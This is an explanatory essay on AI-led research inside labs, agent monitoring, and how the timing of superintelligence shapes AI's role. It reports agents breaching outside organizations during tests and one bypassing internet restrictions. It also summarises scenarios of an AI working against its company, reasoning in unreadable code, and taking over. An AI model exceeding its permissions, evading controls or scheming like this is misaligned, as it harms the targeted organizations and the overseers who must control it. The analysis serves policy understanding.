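Anthropic used a scale developed by Epoch AI to measure how far AI takes charge of each task. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the levels. At AL0, AI is not involved. At AL3, it does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, the highest level, it finds a problem, works out a solution, tests it and deploys it with no human involved.

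By this measure, Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. AL4 is close to the capable employee that Amodei described, so by Anthropic's count Claude already filled that role in about a quarter of the work, though the models may not have been as capable as he had imagined.

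凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then studied how staff did the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the grades. Anthropic therefore chose the records and used its own product for the grading. The grades also have sharp cutoffs, so if many kinds of work were just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all into AL4 by August.

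The two companies' figures cannot be compared because OpenAI counted running time and interventions, while Anthropic graded tasks. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, notes that evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes common measures, such as the share of research spending that goes to capital, which should rise if companies replace staff with computing power. The main outside check so far is METR's heavily redacted November study of Anthropic.

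Anthropic also published figures on how it supervises its agents. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Mint reports that an automated monitor checked every action in advance and blocked about one decision in 47,000, which comes to over 21,000 of the more than one billion decisions made that month. A second system reviewed work afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of those reached a person. Staff also supervise their own agents, but AI does nearly all the checking in this part of the system, much as in a workforce where some copies supervise others.

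### Agents that went beyond their permissions

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Nobody had authorized the agents to enter those systems, and they did so even in the companies' own tests, where developers have the most control.

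OpenAI shut down the service that ran its training environments on 20 July, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August, it confined its new model Astra to more secure research environments after early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. Anthropic suspended some of its own testing and training, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

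Most of the restricted computing power went to other models, according to OpenAI's data. In the week after 7 August, the reinforcement-learning work it analysed used 59.2% less computing power for Astra-class models and 17.2% more for other models, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that the other models had been using about three times as much as Astra, and that the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI concludes that discussions about the pace of AI should cover what companies do with computing power freed by new rules. A limit on one model may otherwise speed up work on the next one.

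Despite the summer's measures, an agent in training bypassed OpenAI's restrictions on internet access in September, and the company said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Most of these measures limited agents' access or paused work temporarily, without making the models less capable or turning them into tools.

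### What campaigners and governments would permit

Two imaginary systems help show what each public proposal would restrict. One is a superintelligent oracle that only answers questions. The other is an agent that moves a company's money without supervision but is no more capable than a good accountant.

The Statement on Superintelligence, published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it. Its signatories include the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. The statement describes AI tools favorably, but the prohibition is based on capability, so it would cover a superintelligence that served as a tool and would not cover less capable AI. A separate proposal by Aguirre, a co-founder of the institute, would also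 regulate autonomy.

The 2026 calls to pace AI development are mostly about how fast capability grows. In June, Anthropic asked for a system that would let companies in several countries slow or pause development together and verify that the others had done so. The company argued that if one laboratory stopped alone, another would take the lead, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

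*Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement from July, makes a similar case. It says that leading companies believe they are close to automating AI research, that this could put progress beyond human control, and that the world lacks the means to slow it deliberately. It calls for the option to slow down but does not specify when to use it.

*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the Washington think tank IFP, examines this argument for American policymakers. IFP finds evidence of rapid progress towards full automation but is much less certain how much that would speed up AI development or how dangerous it would be. It still supports some preparation, partly because a public backlash might otherwise produce poorly reasoned measures such as broad bans on new data centres.

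Pacing would delay the superintelligent oracle without forbidding it, and it would not affect the accountant. It could also reduce AI autonomy inside AI companies. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its figures to change if developers coordinated on pace. One way to slow down would be to let Claude lead less of the research.

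Amodei's essay of 12 September turned the idea into a political dispute. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Amodei called for government regulation and industry support for a broader slowdown. President Trump dismissed the fears as "a hoax" and rejected new rules. Sam Altman of OpenAI also wanted a slower pace but argued that companies could manage it themselves.

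In August, Zuckerberg had already argued against delaying model releases. He accepts that competitors copy new ideas within months, but he thinks even a two-month lead is extremely valuable because people always want the most advanced models. He argues that holding back American models by a month could help foreign rivals. Meta proposes instead that companies give the government unfinished versions of new models, so that officials can protect critical systems before the public release. The proposal would not restrict what the finished models may do.

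On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and its reported terms limit neither capability nor autonomy. A company could build both the oracle and the accountant under it if the required controls and auditors were in place. Those terms also wouldn't prevent changes like Anthropic's October switch to automated approval in most of its Claude apps. The 2026 Singapore Consensus is closer to a rule about roles, since it recommends that humans make the decisions where actions are risky or hard to reverse, but it is advice from researchers.

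Outside scrutiny of AI companies has advanced further than limits on what AI may do. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organizations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would verify its safety practices, report incidents and track measures such as the share of research that Claude leads. The terms of that access matter, as the redactions in METR's November study show, because the public will learn only what the company allows evaluators to publish, even though evaluators inside the company can see how much agents do on their own.

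## How does the date of arrival change the role?

Timing could change the role of a superintelligent system by affecting which technical methods developers have, how mature non-agentic designs are, how far law and institutions have adapted, and whether people can review AI's work as fast as AI produces it. The date human-level AI arrives matters more for the methods and designs, while the speed of the transition from there to superintelligence matters more for review. Both affect whether law and institutions have time to adapt. METR needed eleven weeks to study Anthropic's progress, and legislators usually need years to act on such a study.

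### The methods developers have

Superintelligence is more likely to be an agent if it arrives early. One built in 2028 would probably be a direct descendant of today's agents, because developers would have had little time to try anything else. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, trains a model called Agent-2 almost continuously by reinforcement learning on video games, coding problems and research tasks. Thousands of copies of Agent-2 then help to build its successor, Agent-3.

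If superintelligence arrives later, developers will have more methods to choose from, but the new methods might be less suited to building tools. In the scenario, Agent-3 no longer has to reason in written English and instead uses "neuralese", an internal code that people can't read. A different breakthrough might make models easier to inspect. Nobody knows which kind will come first, so a later date makes it less certain that superintelligence would act as an agent, but doesn't make it likely to be a tool.

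The speed of the transition also matters if AI systems choose how their successors are designed. In AI 2027, Agent-4 designs Agent-5 within a couple of months, possibly on entirely new principles, so what OpenBrain's staff have learned about Agent-4 may not apply to Agent-5. If the transition took ten years, they could study each design before anyone built the next.

### Time for other designs to mature

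LawZero began work on Scientist AI in June 2025. It would have had two and a half years to develop the design by the end of 2027, and fifteen by the middle of 2040. The difference matters because nobody has yet shown that the design works.

Extra years would not necessarily help a non-agentic system catch up with agents, though. If agents have ten times as much effective compute, and effective compute grows tenfold a year for both, the non-agentic system will stay a year behind. To close the gap, its developers would have to increase their funding and computing power faster than their rivals do, or governments would have to slow the rivals down.

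AI systems doing research might also complete years of design work in months. In one ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain goes back to Safer-1, a system that reasons in readable English, and hundreds of researchers use it to develop a better-behaved successor very quickly. But research now moves too fast for unassisted people, so OpenBrain needs Agent-4, which it distrusts, to help train Safer-1. A fast transition could supply plenty of AI labour for building a safer system just when people are least able to tell whether the AIs are doing that work honestly.

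### Law and institutions

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a tenfold speedup in technological change, with no speedup in people, to living through the technological changes of 1925 to 2025 while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. A law that takes two years to pass would take effect after twenty years' worth of change. The speed of the transition therefore matters for every law that legislators have not passed when it begins.

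The date of arrival determines how many laws, treaties and regulators exist when superintelligence appears. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite time lags and the precedents set by early decisions as reasons not to leave every problem to a later superintelligence. In *AI 2027*, government officials join a committee to oversee OpenBrain only in October 2027, after a whistleblower leaks a memo about Agent-4. By then Agent-4 controls much of the company's daily work, including its cybersecurity.

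A later arrival helps only if people use the extra years to prepare. If legislators dismiss superintelligence until a year before it arrives, they will have about a year to prepare whether it arrives in 2028 or 2045.

### Keeping up with the work

Suppose each person is responsible for w AI workdays per human workday, and checking one of them takes a fraction c of a person's day. People can check everything only while

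c × w ≤ 1

In August 2026, OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. If checking an agent-workday took a person a tenth of a day, which is a made-up figure, each person could check at most ten a day. The staff would reach that limit once the amount of AI work had doubled another 1.7 times. Whatever the calendar date, that would take about seven months if the amount doubled every four months, and almost three and a half years if it doubled every two years.

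People could keep up indefinitely if c halved each time w doubled. Better automatic tests and proof checkers could make this possible, and a slow transition gives people time to build them. In *AI 2027*, checking becomes harder, and people need several days to double-check what Agent-3 does in one. If a day of each copy's work takes three days to check, reviewing all 200,000 copies would take 600,000 people. OpenBrain, which has about 3,000 employees in early 2026, uses Agent-2 to help with the checking, so a weaker system supervises a stronger one.

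### Four combinations of date and speed

Four published accounts show how the role might differ with the timing: *AI 2027*, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, *AI 2040* and *AI as Normal Technology*. *AI 2040* is a plan published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group that also produced *AI 2027*. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect its effects to take decades.

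In the table, "early" means human-level AI arrives before about 2030, and "late" means it arrives after about 2040. A fast transition to superintelligence takes up to two years, and a slow one takes at least ten.

| | Fast transition | Slow transition |
|---|---|---|
| Early arrival | AI runs research, then most of the government and economy. People approve decisions they can't check. (*AI 2027*) | AI does most paid work within international limits. The US and Chinese governments set the pace. (*AI 2040*) |
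| Late arrival | AI advises on urgent decisions and acts where waiting is costly. People rely on laws and agreements made in advance. (*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*) | AI consists of tools and supervised agents. Controlling them is a growing part of people's jobs. (*AI as Normal Technology*) |

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* fits its category least well. MacAskill and Moorhouse see a serious chance of AI far smarter than people within a decade, and in their main example the upheaval lasts ten years. But their argument would apply to a fast transition at any date, and they concentrate on what people can do beforehand, which a late date would give them more time to do.

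The table organizes possibilities and is not evidence that timing causes the differences. The four accounts also differ on technology and politics, and the same group wrote both accounts of an early arrival.

### Who decides in *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and colleagues say the AI Futures Project based its scenario on trends, feedback from more than a hundred people and about 25 tabletop exercises. The scenario is still mostly informed guesswork. Its two endings diverge in October 2027, when the oversight committee votes on whether OpenBrain may keep using Agent-4 despite signs that it is working against the company.

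| Time in the scenario | What AI does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Orders food and edits code | Users, who confirm purchases |
| January 2027 | Carries out experiments in teams | Researchers, each of whom manages a team of AIs |
| June 2027 | Makes a week's worth of progress overnight | AI for most of the research; the best human researchers still add some ideas |
| September 2027 | Runs research and cybersecurity | Agent-4 in practice; staff resemble a company's board of directors |
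| Race ending, mid-2028 | Controls OpenBrain's computing power and advises the government | Officials must approve major decisions but almost always accept Agent-5's advice |
| Race ending, 2029 | Runs a growing robot economy | A successor AI; human leaders only appear to lead |
| Slowdown ending, February 2028 | Advises OpenBrain's chief executive and the President | People, with a system better than top experts as their consultant |
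| Slowdown ending, April 2028 | Does research at a level far above the best humans | The committee formally; human safety researchers can't keep up |

In the race ending, OpenBrain grants Agent-5 more autonomy one area at a time, and nobody formally hands power to AI. People keep the right to approve its major decisions even after they can no longer judge them. Kokotajlo and colleagues place the last plausible chance for people to keep control in December 2027. Six months later, Agent-5 still needs permission for high-level decisions, but by 2030 its successor has killed almost everyone.

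An early arrival and a fast transition don't rule out a limited role for the AI, however. In the slowdown ending, the President asks Safer-3 for strategies to deal with China. It lists three, and he makes a real choice among them, deciding to race for military and economic dominance rather than seek a deal.

Very few people have such a choice. The committee in the slowdown ending has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials. It controls changes to the written rules that guide the AI. Its members have to decide whether those rules should serve all humanity, only Americans or the committee itself, but they mostly try to avoid the question.

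### Who decides in *AI 2040*

Kokotajlo and his colleagues recommend the path described in their newer scenario, also called Plan A. In it, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments agree to delay it until 2040. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim was to spread development over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". Companies in several countries would keep building more capable systems, but slowly and under a deal each side could verify.

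The two governments therefore make the first big decision, and companies decide how to improve their systems within the agreed limits. According to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, the plan includes a pause in the mid-2030s at the level of top-expert-dominating AI. People would then have systems that could do all white-collar work while they decided whether and how to go further.

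Day-to-day work passes to AI much sooner. By the mid-2030s, only 8% of Americans have paid work. Average real wealth grows about 200-fold during the decade, or roughly 70% a year, partly because a "Citizen's Dividend" shares out the gains. The transition is slow only compared with *AI 2027*, and legislators would still have to deal with an economy that doubles about every 16 months.

Scott Alexander, another co-author of *AI 2027*, calls the plan a "wish list" in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubts the plan's politics. By about 2028, American leaders would have to accept that superintelligence is near and that they must deal with China to control it. The reader thinks leaders who believed this would probably take over the AI companies. Officials, rather than executives, would then make many of the decisions, even if the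 date stayed at 2040.

In Plan A, governments slow the transition using the control they already have to stop companies from going faster. This reverses the usual assumption that a slow transition is what lets governments gain control.

### Preparing for a fast transition

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against assuming that AI will either take over or solve every problem for its makers. Even if a superintelligence does what people intend, someone still has to decide who controls it, what rights digital minds have and who may claim resources in space.

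Before the transition, governments, companies and voters make those decisions. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries, so that no small group gains control of all the most capable AI. They also want institutions ready in advance for new problems, such as property claims in space. Once the transition begins, people have less time for each decision and depend more on AI advice. Their earlier choices determine how many AI advisers there are, who can consult them and which decisions the law reserves for people.

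AI's role would also vary by field. Progress would speed up most in subjects like mathematics and computer science, where researchers can work by reasoning or simulation, and less in drug development, where experiments are slow and waiting for human approval adds little to the total time.

If human-level AI arrived in 2045, governments would have two more decades to make these arrangements, so people could start with better rules. But the transition itself would be no easier to follow, and people would have no more time to correct a mistake once progress accelerated.

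### Gradual adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organizations to keep control of advanced AI, and they predict that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling it. They reject the usual concept of superintelligence, so they describe a world with very capable systems but no single moment when superintelligence arrives.

Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, divide the process into four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as large language models. Companies turn it into products, such as an AI code editor. Early users try them, perhaps by making simple apps for themselves. Finally, society adapts to what has become possible. Different people make the decisions at each stage, and any of them can slow the process. Narayanan stresses the gap between a capable model and a useful product, which tests of the model don't measure.

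Some evidence from outside AI companies supports this. Anthropic, for example, found that people gave its agents less autonomy than the models could handle. But inside an AI company, the inventors, product makers and first users are often the same people. By Anthropic's count, Claude went from leading almost none of the company's AI research to leading about a quarter of it in six months. A laboratory could go from human-level AI to superintelligence in two years while hospitals take twenty to adopt AI.

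*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI similar to earlier technologies. Slow adoption of today's systems doesn't show how quickly people would adopt a system that could manage its own installation, train the staff and deal with the regulator.

AI progress might also stall. *Advanced AI possible futures*, a set of scenarios from the European think tank CFG, includes one called "Plateau", in which data runs short and AI settles into useful but narrow applications, with small, cheap models adapted to local languages. AI would then mostly be a tool, because nobody could build a superintelligent agent. In the scenario, models still fail at basic reasoning in 2026. That year's results in mathematics contradict this, but progress could still stall later.

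### Does a slow transition keep people in charge?

A slow transition gives people time to notice problems and change the rules, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could still lose control, even without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or any AI trying to seize power.

They argue that governments and companies pay attention to people partly because of voting and consumer choice. But governments also need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, and companies need workers and customers. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, a share that has changed little in over a century. If AI does the work more cheaply, both governments and companies can do without most people's cooperation.

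Suppose a government taxes all income at the same rate. If labour earns 60% of the income, a general strike threatens at least 60% of tax revenue. If labour's share falls to 5%, the share of revenue directly at risk also falls to 5%. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to oil-dependent countries, whose governments depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.

Competition drives the process. A company that keeps strict human oversight loses business to one that delegates more to AI, and a country that keeps humans in its army or civil service fears falling behind its rivals. People who gain from automation can use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes further automation easier.

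This can happen even if AI is not very autonomous. A health minister who has followed an AI's advice for fifteen years may still sign every order, but the ministry may no longer employ anyone who could write a different plan. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar outcome for whole countries, where people vote and politicians formally decide, but AI systems shape the choices, draft the laws and carry them out.

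The warning signs may also come late. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first because AI makes the remaining human work more valuable, then collapse before automation is complete. Workers would have higher pay for years and little reason to object. A slow transition would make this period longer.

Sharing out the profits of AI would protect people's incomes but not necessarily their influence, because they would live on payments from a state that no longer depended on their taxes. In *AI 2040*, the dividend makes people rich at a time when very few of them work. The plan relies on political institutions continuing to serve people who have lost most of their economic leverage.

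*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios that combine gradual human disempowerment with uninterrupted progress in AI. That combination is doubtful because AI development needs electricity, factories, investors and reasonably stable governments. If AI caused mass unemployment and political unrest, the unrest might also interrupt AI development and give people a chance to change course. But if living standards rose throughout, as in *AI 2040*, that unrest might not occur.

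The comparison with oil states also has exceptions, such as Norway, which was a well-established democracy before it found large amounts of oil and remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive a new source of revenue if they already exist, which favors a late arrival as well as a slow transition. The example is only partly reassuring, because most Norwegians still work and pay taxes, and the police and army still consist of people who can refuse an order.

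People could also use AI to defend their interests. A citizens' group with a superintelligent adviser could examine a thousand-page law that no member had time to read. Whether this balances the advantage of governments and large companies depends on who has access to the best systems. MacAskill and Moorhouse want to settle that question early. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that companies need people to control AI, so human labour would keep some of its value. Kulveit and colleagues, however, expect competition to penalize companies that keep people in control.

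The argument gives good reasons to doubt that a slow transition is enough, but it doesn't show how likely the bad outcome is. Its best evidence concerns governments that need their citizens less, and none of the historical cases involves a state that could replace nearly all its citizens. A slow transition would still let people measure what is happening. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the money it spends without supervision. A legislature could act on those figures over ten years but probably not over ten months. Kulveit and colleagues also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

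### How the role changes the date

The roles that companies give AI before superintelligence also affect when superintelligence arrives. In *AI 2027*, algorithmic progress is 1.5 times as fast with Agent-1 as it would be without AI, three times as fast with Agent-2 and about fifty times as fast with Agent-4. Progress speeds up partly because the models improve and partly because people leave more decisions to them.

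Suppose a research cycle takes ten days, with nine for coding and experiments and one for people to decide what to try next. If AI does the nine days' work 50 times as fast and people still take a day to decide, each cycle takes 1.18 days and research goes about 8.5 times as fast. If AI makes the decisions too, also 50 times as fast, research goes 50 times as fast. Ten years of research would then take about two and a half months, compared with fourteen months if people kept making the decisions.

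In this example, human decisions delay the result by about a year. That is a long time in a race between companies but short compared with the differences between forecasts. If scarce chips slowed the experiments, human decisions would still add about a year, but a smaller share of the total time. The delay would be longer if people had to approve each experiment.

Safer designs can also slow research. In the slowdown ending, Safer-1 makes AI research only 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4, so ten years' worth of research would take six months with Safer-1 and under two months with Agent-4. OpenBrain loses its lead over its Chinese rival as a result, so limiting one company's AI may affect who builds superintelligence more than it affects when superintelligence arrives.

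Limits on AI outside research do less to delay superintelligence. A rule that doctors must approve every prescription wouldn't directly slow an AI laboratory, though it might reduce the revenue that pays for new chips. Companies could also keep selling supervised tools to the public while their own researchers used far more autonomous agents. To delay superintelligence, governments would have to limit what AI does inside the companies that develop it.

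A company that lets agents run its research is likely to reach superintelligence sooner, and by then it will already depend on agents. An early date and a highly autonomous AI would occur together because both follow from the decision to automate research. If a chip shortage delayed that company by ten years, it might still make the same decision, so a later date alone might not make the AI less autonomous.

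### Reasons to think the date matters less

Bostrom compared oracles, genies and sovereigns without assuming when anyone would build them. His warning that an operator can use an oracle much like a genie applies as well in 2080 as in 2030. Gwern's argument about competition doesn't depend on the date either, because a company that waits for human approval is slower than one that doesn't.

*AI 2027* contains a good argument against putting much weight on timing. Its two endings share the same technology, people and events until October 2027, when the committee votes 6–4 to continue using Agent-4 in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other. Two changed votes would have given AI a different role a few months later without changing the date of human-level AI. This shows only what Kokotajlo and colleagues consider plausible, but even people who expect a very early arrival think AI could end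 up as either a tool or an agent.

The number of competitors may matter more than the year. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes the scenario so that two American companies, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, are a month behind OpenBrain at the start of 2027. OpenBrain could then lose its lead by spending a few weeks on extra safety tests. A company with a five-year lead in 2028 would be freer to keep its system a tool than one with a month's lead in 2048.

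Whether technical work succeeds could also matter more than the date. If LawZero showed next year that Scientist AI works and costs no more than an agent, an early superintelligence could be an oracle. If nobody ever finds a reliable way to check an AI's goals, twenty more years would mostly lead to more capable agents whose goals people still couldn't check.

An enforceable ban on superhuman agents would keep AI in a limited role whether superintelligence arrived in 2028 or 2048. A later arrival would give governments more time to pass the ban, and a slow transition would give them longer to find and close its loopholes. But the extra time helps only if governments want the ban, and it doesn't guarantee that they will.
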